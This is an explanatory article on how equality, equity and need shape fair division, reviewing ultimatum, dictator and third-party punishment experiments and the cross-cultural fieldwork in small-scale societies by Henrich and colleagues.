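# Equality, equity and need across cultures: what experiments and surveys show about dividing fairly

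## What equality, equity and need mean and how researchers measure them

Distributive justice concerns how a group should share things its members want, such as income, food, medical care or the proceeds of joint work. Philosophers have long argued over which divisions are right. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists mostly study which divisions people call fair and which they choose when they have real money to divide.

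Suppose two people, A and B, earn 12 dollars together by making 12 units of something. A made 8 of the units and B made 4, and B needs 9 dollars for medicine. Under equality, everyone gets the same share regardless of what they contributed or lack, so A and B get 6 dollars each. Under equity, shares are proportional to contribution, so A gets 8 dollars and B gets 4. Under need, shares depend on what each person lacks, so B gets 9 dollars for the medicine and A gets the remaining 3. A and B could each defend any of these divisions as fair.

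### The three rules

The trio of equality, equity and need goes back to the American social psychologist Morton Deutsch. Equity theory, which grew out of work by the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, was the leading account of justice in his field in the 1960s and early 1970s. In its simplest form, it holds that people judge rewards fair when they are proportional to contributions. In 1972 a colleague, Melvin Lerner, invited Deutsch to a conference on what makes a just society, and soon afterwards asked him to write for a journal issue on the justice motive. Deutsch reviewed the existing research and became, as he recalled in *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology* (1999), "quite dissatisfied" with equity theory. His resulting 1975 paper, *Equity, Equality, and Need*, treats equity as one value among several and argues that which one people use depends on the goal their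 group is pursuing. He later thought he had been studying justice for years without noticing, since his doctoral research had compared a cooperative, egalitarian system of rewards with a competitive, meritocratic one.

All three rules leave details for the divider to decide, even equality, which looks the simplest. Konow, Saijo and Akai (2016), in *Equity versus Equality*, take it to mean equal outcomes rather than equal rights or opportunities, and that is the sense that matters here. But principles of distribution also differ in what they distribute and who counts as a recipient (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Distributive Justice*). Suppose A supports two children and B lives alone. Dividing 12 dollars equally between the two workers gives each of them 6. Dividing it equally among everyone they support, themselves included, gives 3 dollars a head, so A's household gets 9 and B's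 gets 3, the reverse of the division by need.

Under equity, a worker's share is the total multiplied by that worker's fraction of all contributions, so A gets 12 × 8/12 = 8 dollars. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a contribution. Units are easy to count, but B may have worked longer hours, or A may have had the faster machine. Morris and Leung (1999), in *Justice for All?*, a review of research on culture and justice, stress that neither the inputs nor their weights are self-evident, so two observers who both believe in equity can reach different verdicts on the same pay. James Konow proposes an accountability principle, under which fair rewards are proportional to the contributions that people control. If A and B worked equally hard and the machine explains the whole difference in output, under this principle each should get 6 dollars. An observer who sees only the 6–6 split cannot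 tell whether the divider believes in equality or in a version of equity that excludes the effects of luck.

Merit is a looser idea than equity because it justifies a larger share for performance, effort or contribution without specifying how much larger. Paying A 7 dollars and B 5 rewards merit but gives A less than a proportional share.

In *Needs-Based Justice*, the philosopher David Miller sets out problems with dividing by need. One is where need ends and preference begins. B's medicine clearly counts as a need and a concert ticket at the same price presumably does not, but many demands fall in between. Another is what to do when several people are in need. Suppose there are 12 dollars to divide, and A lacks 6 for food while B lacks 9 for medicine. If the greatest need has first claim, B still gets 9 and A gets 3. If shares are proportional to need, B gets 12 × 9/15 = 7.20 dollars and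 A gets 4.80, so neither can buy what they lack.

"Equity" means different things in different fields. In work that builds on Adams and Deutsch, it means proportion to contribution, as it does here. In writing on public services, it can cover almost any standard of fair distribution. *Notes on alternative conceptions of equity* (Vernez, 1978) examines five, including need and egalitarianism. Some studies of children and of health care use "equity" for giving more to the worse off. A researcher who follows that usage would call the 3–9 split equitable, while one in Adams's tradition would call the 8–4 split equitable.

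### How researchers find out which rule people use

The best-known instrument is the ultimatum game. The German economist Werner Güth and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, published the first experiment with it in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed amount. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 12 dollars and offers must be in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money prefers 1 dollar to nothing, so a proposer who also cares only about money, and expects this, offers 1 dollar and keeps 11.

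The predicted 11–1 split follows only if no responder would carry out a threat that costs money once the offer is made. Without that assumption, every possible split can result from an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone). For example, if a responder would refuse anything under 5 dollars, the proposer's best offer is 5 dollars, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold. Refusing a positive offer is strong evidence against pure self-interest because the responder gives up money to do so.

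Offers are much harder to interpret. A proposer who offers 6 dollars may think 6 is fair or may fear that the responder will refuse less. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, also point out that the money in the standard game is "manna from heaven" that neither player earned, and that players seem to treat it as if both had contributed equally. Equity and equality then both imply a 6–6 split, so the standard game cannot distinguish them.

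The dictator game removes the responder's right to refuse, so one player splits the sum without fear of rejection. To study equity, experimenters can add a stage of work. Konow and colleagues had participants in the United States and Japan perform a task that generated earnings, then arbitrarily picked dictators to allocate those earnings. In such a design the experimenter knows who contributed what and can distinguish equal shares from shares proportional to contribution.

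Self-interest makes dictators' choices harder to interpret. If A is the dictator and keeps 8 dollars, an equitable split would give A that amount, but a somewhat greedy person who feels awkward about taking everything might also keep 8. A dictator in B's position who keeps only 4 is better evidence for equity, since B could have appealed to equality to keep 6. A dictator's gift also depends partly on the options available, so it shouldn't be read as a fixed quantity of generosity. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed a large survey of dictator games and found that an option to take money from the other player made a significant difference, where the original analysis had found none. FORRT's *Dictator games* page, part of a catalogue of replications, lists their re-analysis as a mixed verdict on the original.

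Economists who want to remove self-interest use spectators, who divide real money between other people and get none of it, rather than stakeholders, who get part of the money they divide. Because the experimenter controls the facts, researchers can ask quite precise questions in a spectator study. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden put Americans and Norwegians in identical situations and told them where the inequality between two other people had come from and what it would cost to redistribute. If the two groups then choose differently, the reason is unlikely to be that they hold different beliefs about how people generally get rich.

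A drawback of spectator studies is that the spectator gives nothing up. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu (2026) argue that existing designs mostly either remove self-interest to isolate a person's judgement of what is fair, or observe behaviour under self-interest and cannot distinguish a weak commitment to one ideal from a strong commitment to another. Spectator studies also tend to start from a fixed list of fairness views, typically egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian, and then estimate how many people hold each. That list leaves out people who would divide according to need, and participants can't apply that rule if the experiment gives them no information about need.

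Hypothetical stories are cheaper than experiments and can deal with matters that no experimenter could stage, such as who should get a scarce organ. The researcher describes a situation, for instance a manager who gives an older employee a larger bonus than a younger and more productive one, and asks whether it is fair or what the respondent would do. The researcher can also change one detail at a time and compare the answers. One weakness is that respondents can give a noble answer without having to act on it. Another is that the same story may not mean the same thing in different countries. People may see the older employee's bonus differently where firms usually pay by seniority than where they pay by results, so respondents in the two places are in effect judging different cases. Morris and Leung make a related criticism of early cross-national research, in which researchers did not always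 show that an instrument was valid in each setting before they interpreted the differences.

Attitude surveys ask for general opinions, such as whether income gaps are too large or what a company director ought to earn. They can cover large representative samples over decades, which laboratory experiments cannot. But answers to general questions reflect both people's ideas of fairness and their beliefs about the world. *Fairness across the world* (2020), a presentation of a later study by Ingvild Almås and others, separates the two. People may differ in how much inequality they accept because they disagree about which inequalities are fair or about what causes inequality. Two respondents who both think hard work deserves more can give opposite answers about taxing the rich if one believes that the rich worked for their money and the other believes that they were lucky. Konow and colleagues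 add that an objection to present levels of inequality does not show whether a person wants equality or only a smaller gap, which equity might also recommend.

Unlike most laboratory experiments, field studies observe divisions that matter to the people who make them, among people who will meet again. An anthropologist might live with a band of hunters and weigh each portion of meat, or an economist might follow pay and resignations inside a firm. Because the stakes are real and the relationships continue, motives are hard to separate. Fehr and Wu list several that observed behaviour can combine: concern for the distribution, reciprocity, efficiency, image and strategy. A hunter who gives away most of a carcass may believe in equal shares, may be repaying last week's meat, or may want a good reputation. Konow and colleagues went into the laboratory to keep out reputation and strategic self-interest,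 but this also removed much of what sharing normally involves.

### Whose choices the data describe

Most of what psychologists know about fairness comes from studies of a small part of the world's population. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called this group WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They objected that behavioural scientists routinely made claims about people in general from such samples alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, over 90 per cent of participants in experiments still come from the United States, Canada and a few countries in Western Europe, with 70 per cent from the United States alone. The rest of the world has about 87 per cent of the population but supplies between 5 and 8 per cent of participants.

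If American students divide the 12 dollars 8–4, the split may reflect something about human beings, about Americans, or about students who have spent their lives getting grades in proportion to their marks. Only other samples can show which. The encyclopedia entry also reports that the people who coined the term WEIRD warn against treating everyone else as one kind, which would be like grouping cobras, robins and ticks together as non-penguins. They also warn against ranking societies on a single scale from less to more WEIRD, and against treating the acronym as a theory of why people differ.

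To explain why societies divide things differently, researchers need to measure what else varies between them. One such factor is market integration, the extent to which a household lives by buying and selling. Researchers are interested in it because regular trade with strangers may teach people rules for dealing fairly with them. They often measure it as the share of calories that a household buys, so a family that hunts or grows 70 per cent of its calories and buys the rest scores 30 per cent. The measure is most useful in small-scale societies, communities of foragers, herders or small farmers who live largely outside states and markets, because households there can differ greatly in how much they buy.

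The other common measure is a scale from individualism to collectivism, which describes how far a culture puts personal goals before those of the group. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made it popular. In 1980 he took average answers to value questions from many countries and looked for the dimensions along which they varied. On his scale the United States is near the individualist end and China is highly collectivist. Researchers have often predicted from this that individualists will prefer equity and collectivists equality.

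The scale has known problems. Konow and colleagues point out that nationality is a poor stand-in for culture, since one country can contain several cultures and several countries can share one. Measuring the trait person by person has its own problem, because people tend to rate themselves against the norm around them. Someone in a collectivist society who is a little more independent than their neighbours may report being very independent. Morris and Leung discuss a more basic doubt, that such general values may exist only as patterns in national averages and not as beliefs that any individual consults when dividing money.

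### Agreeing on fairness and agreeing on a division

A and B may both sincerely want to divide the 12 dollars fairly and still disagree about how to do it. Fehr and Wu distinguish a fairness ideal, which is a principle such as equality, merit, need or entitlement, from a reference outcome, which is the particular division someone regards as fair after applying one or more ideals to the facts. A and B may hold different ideals and so arrive at 8–4 and 3–9. They may also share an ideal but reach different divisions because A thinks skill explains the 8 units and B thinks the machine does. Or they may agree on 6–6 for different reasons, then disagree in a later case where those reasons support different divisions.

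So a shared commitment to fairness leads people to one division only if they also agree on which ideal applies, what the relevant facts are, and who belongs to the group. Researchers have to test for that agreement separately for strangers and relatives, for wages and medicine, and for societies that differ in how their members make a living.

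## How people in different societies bargain with strangers

Strangers who will never meet again are the simplest case because they have no past favours to repay. If both players in an ultimatum game care only about money, the proposer should offer 1 of 10 units and the responder should accept it.

Real players rarely behave this way. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that university students, who made up nearly all the early participants, offer 40 to 45 per cent on average and most often exactly half. Student responders reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In the dictator game, students give 20 to 30 per cent on average, and the most common gift is nothing.

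### A model of the dislike of unequal payoffs

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people care about money but also dislike unequal payoffs. For two players, their model is:

utility = own payoff − α × (shortfall against the other) − β × (lead over the other)

A player can't be both behind and ahead, so at most one of the two penalties applies. The number α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, the willingness to give something up to avoid getting less than another person. β measures advantageous inequity aversion, the willingness to give something up to avoid getting more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is below 1, which means nobody would destroy a unit of their own money just to shrink their lead by one unit.

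Suppose a proposer with 10 units offers s of them, fewer than 5, to a responder with α = 0.5. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − s, which is 10 − 2s more than the responder gets. Accepting therefore has a utility of s − 0.5 × (10 − 2s), or 2s − 5. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and has a utility of 0, so the responder rejects any offer below 2.5 units. Accepting an offer of 2, for example, would leave the proposer with 8 and give the responder a utility of −1.

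The lowest acceptable share of the total is α / (1 + 2α). An α of one third gives a threshold of 20 per cent, so if half of students refuse 20 per cent, about half of them have an α above one third. The threshold rises with α but never reaches 50 per cent, so the model can't explain responders who refuse more than half the money.

Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the behaviour of dictators less well. Each unit given away reduces the dictator's payoff by one unit and their lead by two, so a dictator should give nothing if β is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above 0.5. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) pooled more than 600 experimental treatments and found an average gift of about 28 per cent. Roughly 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing and 17 per cent gave half, so nearly half gave amounts the model rules out. Fehr and Schmidt chose straight-line penalties for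 simplicity, and a penalty that grew faster than the gap would allow gifts between nothing and half.

### Students in different countries

In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991), Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar and colleagues had 27 to 30 pairs of students in each city play ten rounds of the ultimatum game, changing partners each round. By the last round, the most common offer was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but it was 40 per cent in Jerusalem and between 40 and 45 per cent in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo were offered less but did not reject offers more often. Roth's team tentatively attributed this to cultural differences in what students considered a reasonable offer.

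The team also ran a market in each city, in which nine buyers bid for one seller's object. This time the students behaved as self-interest predicts, and competition soon gave the seller nearly all the gain. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain both results without assuming that the bargainers and the buyers were different kinds of people. A responder who dislikes an unequal split can destroy it by refusing, but a buyer who dislikes one can't prevent it, because another buyer will make the higher bid.

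Costa-Gomes and Zauner fitted a different model to the bargaining data in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*. They found that responders in all four countries on average placed a negative value on the proposer's earnings. This motive is cruder than α because it applies no matter who is ahead.

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Responders' behavior varied across regions of the world, but proposers' behavior did not. With one exception, country scores on cultural scales such as Hofstede's could not explain these differences.

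Across all the results, Oosterbeek and colleagues found an average offer of 40 per cent and a rejection rate of 16 per cent. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused less often. Henrich and colleagues, by contrast, had thought that even stakes of three months' income made little difference, and that proposers with a lot at stake offered slightly more, if anything. Proposers also offered more, and responders were more demanding, in experiments that used the "strategy method", in which responders say in advance which offers they would accept.

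### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found unusually low offers among the Machiguenga, who farm cleared forest plots in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent on average, and their most common offer was 15 per cent. When Henrich used the same procedure with graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, they offered 48 per cent.

A group of anthropologists and economists then took the game to 15 small-scale societies, publishing a first summary in 2001 and a full account in 2005. Twelve field researchers tested 564 pairs of foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. Partners were anonymous to each other and played only once. The sum was worth at least a day's local wage, and in a few places eight or ten days' wages. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes instead of cash so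 that the game wouldn't look like gambling.

The table gives the results for ten of the societies, in the figures of Henrich and colleagues.

| Society | Mean offer | Commonest offer | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 50% | Responders saw invented offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Shona (Zimbabwe) | 44% | 50% | 9 of 118 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
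| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any of the 15 societies. But in about half of the societies responders, unlike students, behaved much as self-interest predicts. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, and only one responder refused. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone who accepts 15 per cent has an α of no more than about 0.21. The Hadza, who live by foraging, also made low offers, but their responders refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less.

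The Au and Gnau don't fit the model. Many of their proposers offered more than half, and responders rejected those offers about as often as offers below half. A responder who refused 7 units out of 10 because they disliked being ahead would need a β above 1.75, meaning they would be willing to lose nearly two units to reduce their lead by one.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that this refusal has little to do with how the money is split. In Au and Gnau villages, as across Melanesia, men seek status by giving, and a person who accepts even an unsolicited gift takes on a debt. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, so people often turn down very large gifts. No giver could collect a debt in an anonymous game, so the explanation assumes that players brought the habit with them. The team also proposed this explanation after seeing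 the data, though the high offers themselves reappeared when the researchers went back.

Differences in procedure complicate these comparisons. Kim Hill explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, which may well have encouraged large offers. John Patton recruited the Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador by calling a *minga*, a gathering for communal work. But Patton's results show that procedure can't explain all the differences between groups. The Achuar and Quichua live together and intermarry, he gave them the same instructions, and he paired them at random, so their proposers faced the same chance of refusal. Achuar proposers still offered 43 per cent on average, while Quichua proposers offered 25 per cent.

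### What the first round could explain

To find out why societies differed, the researchers ranked them on how people made a living. They stood in a line, and each compared the society he or she had studied with those studied by the people on either side. They swapped places until nobody needed to move.

One ranking was for payoffs to cooperation, meaning how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga were near the bottom because their families mostly provide for themselves, and the whalers of Lamalera were at the top. Another measure, which the researchers called market integration, averaged rankings for market exchange, settlement size and political complexity.

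The regression they fitted to the average offers was:

mean offer = 26.1% + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (aggregate market integration)

Lamalera scored 7 and 9 on the two measures, giving a predicted average offer of 51.6 per cent. The actual average was 57 per cent. The Machiguenga scored 1 and 4.5, giving a predicted average of 33.6 per cent, and actually offered 26 per cent. Together the two measures accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in average offers between societies.

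That is a lot for two rough rankings, but they were fitted to only about 15 societies, and the researchers who made them already knew how their own groups had played. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings were subjective and say they could not tell whether markets made people fairer or fairness encouraged markets.

The relationship mostly disappeared within societies, which is awkward for the idea that trading teaches people to be fair to strangers. If it did, those who trade most should offer most. Among the Machiguenga, Mapuche, Tsimane', Aché, Au and Gnau, people who worked for wages offered no more or less than people who did not. Tsimane' villages close to the market town of San Borja played no differently from distant ones. The Orma were the clearest exception, as their wage workers offered more. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict offers either.

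The team answers that fairness norms belong to groups, and a person can pick up the local norm without ever going to market. That's plausible, but the theory then rests on comparisons between a small number of societies. The society people belonged to accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers. Most of the variation was among people of the same society, which the rankings of societies can't explain.

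### Measuring markets, religion and community size

A second round of fieldwork dealt with some of these weaknesses. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. The stake was one day's local wage everywhere. The researchers drew random samples of adults, used standard scripts and stopped showing responders invented offers, as some had done before. They measured market integration by the share of calories that households bought, averaged over each community, instead of by rankings. This share ranged from 0 per cent among the Hadza to 100 per cent in Accra and rural Missouri.

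Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game or a third-party punishment game. In the third-party game, one player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say, and an onlooker who has half that sum can pay to punish the divider. For example, if the divider keeps 9 of 10 units, the onlooker can spend 1 of their 5 units to take 3 from the divider. The divider then has 6 units, the recipient 1 and the onlooker 4. An onlooker who cares only about their own money never punishes the divider.

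The team's first paper from this round, *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), found that people in every population became more willing to pay to punish as the division became more unequal. This willingness varied greatly between populations, and those that punished more also gave more in the dictator game.

The table shows the 2010 paper's estimates of the effect on offers, in percentage points of the stake, of moving from no purchased food to all purchased food and of following Islam or Christianity rather than a local religion or none. The estimates control for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

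| Game | Range of mean offers | All food purchased | World religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26–47% | +17 | +6 |
| Ultimatum | 25–51% | +10 | +10 |
| Third-party punishment | 20–43% | +11 | about 0 |

The market effect held up under most of the checks the team tried, including controls for continent. Market integration alone accounted for 52 per cent of the variance in average dictator offers. New Guinea was again the exception, since the Au buy only about 1 per cent of their calories but their dictators gave 41 per cent of the stake. Leaving out the Au raised the share of variance explained to 71 per cent. But all the variables together accounted for only 10 to 14 per cent of the variance in individual offers in each game, so how much of their food people buy helps predict a population's average offer but is a poor guide to what any one member will offer.

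The religion result is much weaker. About 89 per cent of the sample belonged to a world religion, and most of the rest came from four populations: the Hadza, the Samburu of Kenya, the Shuar of Ecuador, and the Dolgan and Nganasan of Siberia. Controlling for continent removed the effect on offers, and Henrich and colleagues call this conclusion tentative.

People in larger communities tended to punish more. The researchers reasoned that gossip can keep people in line in a band of 50 but not in a town of 5,000, where many people have to be willing to punish. They recorded the smallest offer that each responder and onlooker would let pass without punishing. In their model, the most common minimum rises from zero to half the stake as a community grows from 50 to 5,000 people.

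The averages in the supplement by Henrich and colleagues look less orderly. Gusii and Maragoli farmers in Kenya, from communities of around 4,000, demanded 38 and 30 per cent in the ultimatum game. The Samburu, from a community of 2,000, demanded 6 per cent, while the Sursurunga of New Guinea demanded 25 per cent in villages of about 190. Much of the trend towards higher demands in larger communities seems to come from the Gusii and Maragoli. Oddly, the Maragoli gave more as dictators (35 per cent) than they offered in the ultimatum game (25 per cent), where the other player could refuse.

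When researchers returned, these averages had held steady in some societies but not in others. Au proposers offered 43 per cent in the first round and 44 in the second. The Tsimane' average fell from 37 to 27 per cent and the Hadza average from 33 to 26, while Orma dictators gave 31 per cent the first time and 42 the second. Some change is unsurprising, because the researchers had changed the procedure and sometimes worked in different villages. Still, a ten-point shift is as large as the estimated effect on ultimatum game offers of going from buying no food to buying all of it.

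### Do markets make people fairer to strangers?

Henrich and colleagues propose that societies developed norms of fairness toward strangers because these make trade possible, and that people who grow up with the norms come to hold them for their own sake. Markets and fairness could also be linked because fair-minded people move to places with markets. A 2013 review, *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, describes evidence against this from 57 Ethiopian communities. Those with more market contact treated anonymous partners better, and customary rights tie the communities to their land, so selective migration is unlikely to explain the difference.

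Even if migration doesn't explain the pattern, markets may spread more easily where people already treat strangers fairly. The theory also predicts this, so a correlation between markets and fairness can't show whether markets make people fairer, fairness helps markets spread, or both.

Baumard (2010), in *Are variations in economic games really caused by culture?*, questioned the cultural interpretation of these results. People in different places may have much the same sense of fairness but interpret the game differently. Henrich's team chose cash and anonymity because both suggest a market transaction. Someone who rarely uses cash may not see the game that way or connect it with the occasions when they normally share. A low offer is therefore poor evidence that a society shares little, especially among foragers, who share food every day.

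The Orma give the best evidence that people do match a game to something familiar. They also played a public goods game, in which the experimenter increases the money players put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. The Orma named it after the *harambee*, a local collection for things like a school or a road, to which richer households are expected to give more. Richer players did give more in this game, but they offered no more than others in the ultimatum game, which did not remind the Orma of the *harambee*. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) describes how researchers now commonly use such games to measure how prosocial people are. The Orma results suggest that people can apply a sharing rule in one game and not in another.

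*Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people with little market contact make low offers because they are unfamiliar with cash. In the study, 109 Tsimane' and 85 Poles played the dictator game with either money, food or everyday objects. The Tsimane' gave less than the Poles to an anonymous partner whatever they were sharing, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. However, the study compared only two societies, which differ in far more than their use of markets.

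### Half as a rule between strangers

Many people offering exactly half is better evidence of a rule of equal shares than an average offer near 50 per cent. Among the Shona, 65 per cent of proposers offered exactly half, as did 63 per cent in Lamalera and 54 per cent of the Orma, which does look like a shared rule. The Aché had a higher average than the Shona or Orma, at 48 per cent, but their offers were spread around half, and the most common offer, 40 per cent, came from only 22 per cent of them. Machiguenga proposers mostly offered 15 or 25 per cent, and responders accepted, so nobody seems to have found this unreasonable.

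Equal splitting is also more common among ordinary adults than the student data suggest. American dictators who are not students give 40 to 50 per cent on average, and most often half. In the second round, dictators in rural Missouri gave 47 per cent. Equal division between strangers is therefore a widespread rule, particularly in societies where people trade a lot, but some societies do not follow it. People who do follow it may be applying either equality or equity, since both favour an equal split when nobody earned the money.

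The players in the small-scale societies were also probably not complete strangers. The average Hadza camp had 43 people and the average village in the Fijian sample 109, so players who weren't told who their partner was probably still knew everyone it could be. In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 632 people from small villages in Sierra Leone to versions of the ultimatum game that revealed the identity of the proposer, the responder, both or neither. Average offers rose when proposers learned who the responder was, so at least in these villages, offers to an unnamed partner understate what people would offer a neighbour they could identify.

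## Telling fairness apart from fear of rejection, reputation and habit

Half was the most common offer among the Shona and the Orma, but people may offer half without believing in equal shares. A proposer might fear that a lower offer will be refused, worry that neighbours will hear about it, or follow the usual way of splitting things. These motives lead to different offers only when the situation changes.

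### The offer that earns the most

A proposer's average earnings are the amount kept multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. Suppose the sum is 10 units and responders behave as follows.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

A proposer who cares only about money offers 4 of the 10 units, which is close to what students actually offer. An equal split can also be the most profitable offer. If responders accepted 4 units only 80 per cent of the time but always accepted 5, offering 4 would earn 4.8 on average and offering 5 would earn 5. In this example, only the responders who refuse low offers need to care about fairness.

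Henrich and colleagues studied 15 societies. Where responders refused some offers and were more likely to refuse low ones, they estimated the offer that would earn proposers the most. The average offer was above this estimate in all of these societies. The Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania came close to maximising their income, but most other groups offered clearly more than the estimate.

One selfish explanation for high offers is that proposers dislike risk. Keeping 60 per cent for certain is worth the same on average as a two-thirds chance of keeping 90 per cent, but a cautious person prefers the first. For this to explain the Shona's offers, they would have to be so cautious that they valued an even chance of winning 9 dollars at about 4 cents. When researchers gave the Mapuche and the Sangu choices between gambles, both groups tended to like risk, and a person's taste for it did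 not predict their offer.

Pessimism is a better explanation, since proposers had to guess how often responders would refuse. Henrich and colleagues resampled their data at random 1,000 times and calculated the income-maximising offer each time. The highest of the 1,000 results is roughly what a selfish proposer with very pessimistic expectations would offer. The average offer exceeded this by 12 percentage points among the Achuar and 8 points among Sangu herders, but by only 3 or 4 points among the Orma and Shona, and 1 point or less among the Machiguenga and Mapuche. The researchers accept that pessimism could explain these offers, but only if it were extreme and shared by most proposers.

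No estimate was possible for the Aché, Tsimane', Kazakhs and Quichua because nobody in those groups rejected an offer. Much lower offers would probably have succeeded there, but the proposers may not have known that.

In an example from CORE Econ's economics textbook, *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, offers that look generous could come from accurate guesses about what others will accept. Sixty per cent of a group of Kenyan farmers offered 40 per cent or more, compared with 11 per cent of American students. But 89 per cent of the farmers would accept an offer of 40 per cent, so making that offer earned a proposer about 53 per cent of the stake on average, while offering half could earn at most 50 per cent. In Yasawa, Fiji, Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most villagers would accept an offer of zero, so proposers had little reason to fear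 rejection.

### Removing the fear of refusal

The simplest way to measure the effect of fear of rejection is to compare ultimatum offers with dictator gifts, which the recipient cannot refuse. In the first round of fieldwork, dictators among the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane' gave 31, 20 and 32 per cent of the stake. These gifts were 70, 60 and 86 per cent as large as the ultimatum offers in the same societies, and few dictators, if any, gave nothing. If the right to refuse is the only difference between the two games, fear of rejection accounts for about a seventh to two fifths of the average offer.

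The games may differ in other ways too. The Maragoli gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers in the ultimatum game, which doesn't fit the idea that an ultimatum offer reflects generosity plus fear of rejection. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) tested whether differences in dislike of inequality alone could explain how people in 15 societies played the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games. Most of the model's predictions held, but some did not, and the researchers suggest that uncertainty and a taste for revenge may also have affected play.

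Envy could motivate third-party punishment, even in an onlooker with no view about what the recipient deserved. This kind of punishment is appealing as a test of fairness because the onlooker has no share in the divided sum, but onlookers have money of their own and can compare it with the divider's. When an onlooker with 5 units pays 1 to take 3 from a divider who kept 9, the gap between them shrinks from 4 units to 2.

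Spectators avoid this problem because they get nothing, whatever they decide. They also have no reason to lie for gain, which may be why their hypothetical decisions seem to differ little from their real ones. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) asked some people to choose monthly earnings of 500 to 5,700 dollars for a person who might really receive them. Others answered the same questions hypothetically, and their answers were nearly identical.

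Another approach is to ask people directly about the norm. In a method developed by the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, participants read about an action, such as a dictator keeping 9 of 10 dollars, and rate how socially appropriate it is. The experimenter pays those whose rating matches the most common one. Even a participant who sees nothing wrong with keeping 9 dollars has a reason to give the rating they expect from others, so if the group shares a standard, the ratings should reveal it. They do not show whether anyone agrees with the standard or would follow it when doing so costs them money.

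Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture Sometimes Matters*, ran a similar test in nine Tsimane' villages, but asked what people do instead of what they approve of. Players earned money for correctly guessing the most common dictator gift in their village. Gifts differed between villages, and residents were good at guessing their own village's pattern, which roughly matched what they called a fair gift. The ecological and other factors the study examined did not explain the differences. Gurven and colleagues concluded that gifts probably followed local expectations, and that the villages did not have stable, distinct norms of fairness.

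### The same people inside and outside the games

If games measure generosity, people who give more in them should also do more for their neighbours. Gurven and Winking (2008) checked this among the Tsimane' in *Collective Action in Action*. In late 2002 most adults in Cosincho, a village of about 215 people, played the dictator and ultimatum games for roughly a day's wage. Around the same time the researchers bought concrete to finish an abandoned well, which anyone could then use. They recorded who came to dig over nine working days. Only 19 of the 41 eligible men came at all.

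The men who dug on more days did not make reliably larger offers in the games. The correlation was −0.21 in the dictator game and 0.14 in the ultimatum game, and neither differed reliably from zero in a sample of 18. In another village, Fátima, people played the third-party punishment game a week before a priest called for contributions to a communal feast. Members of 10 of the 85 households contributed food or help, while adults from 34 households ate. Taking part in the work had almost no correlation (0.09) with offers in the game.

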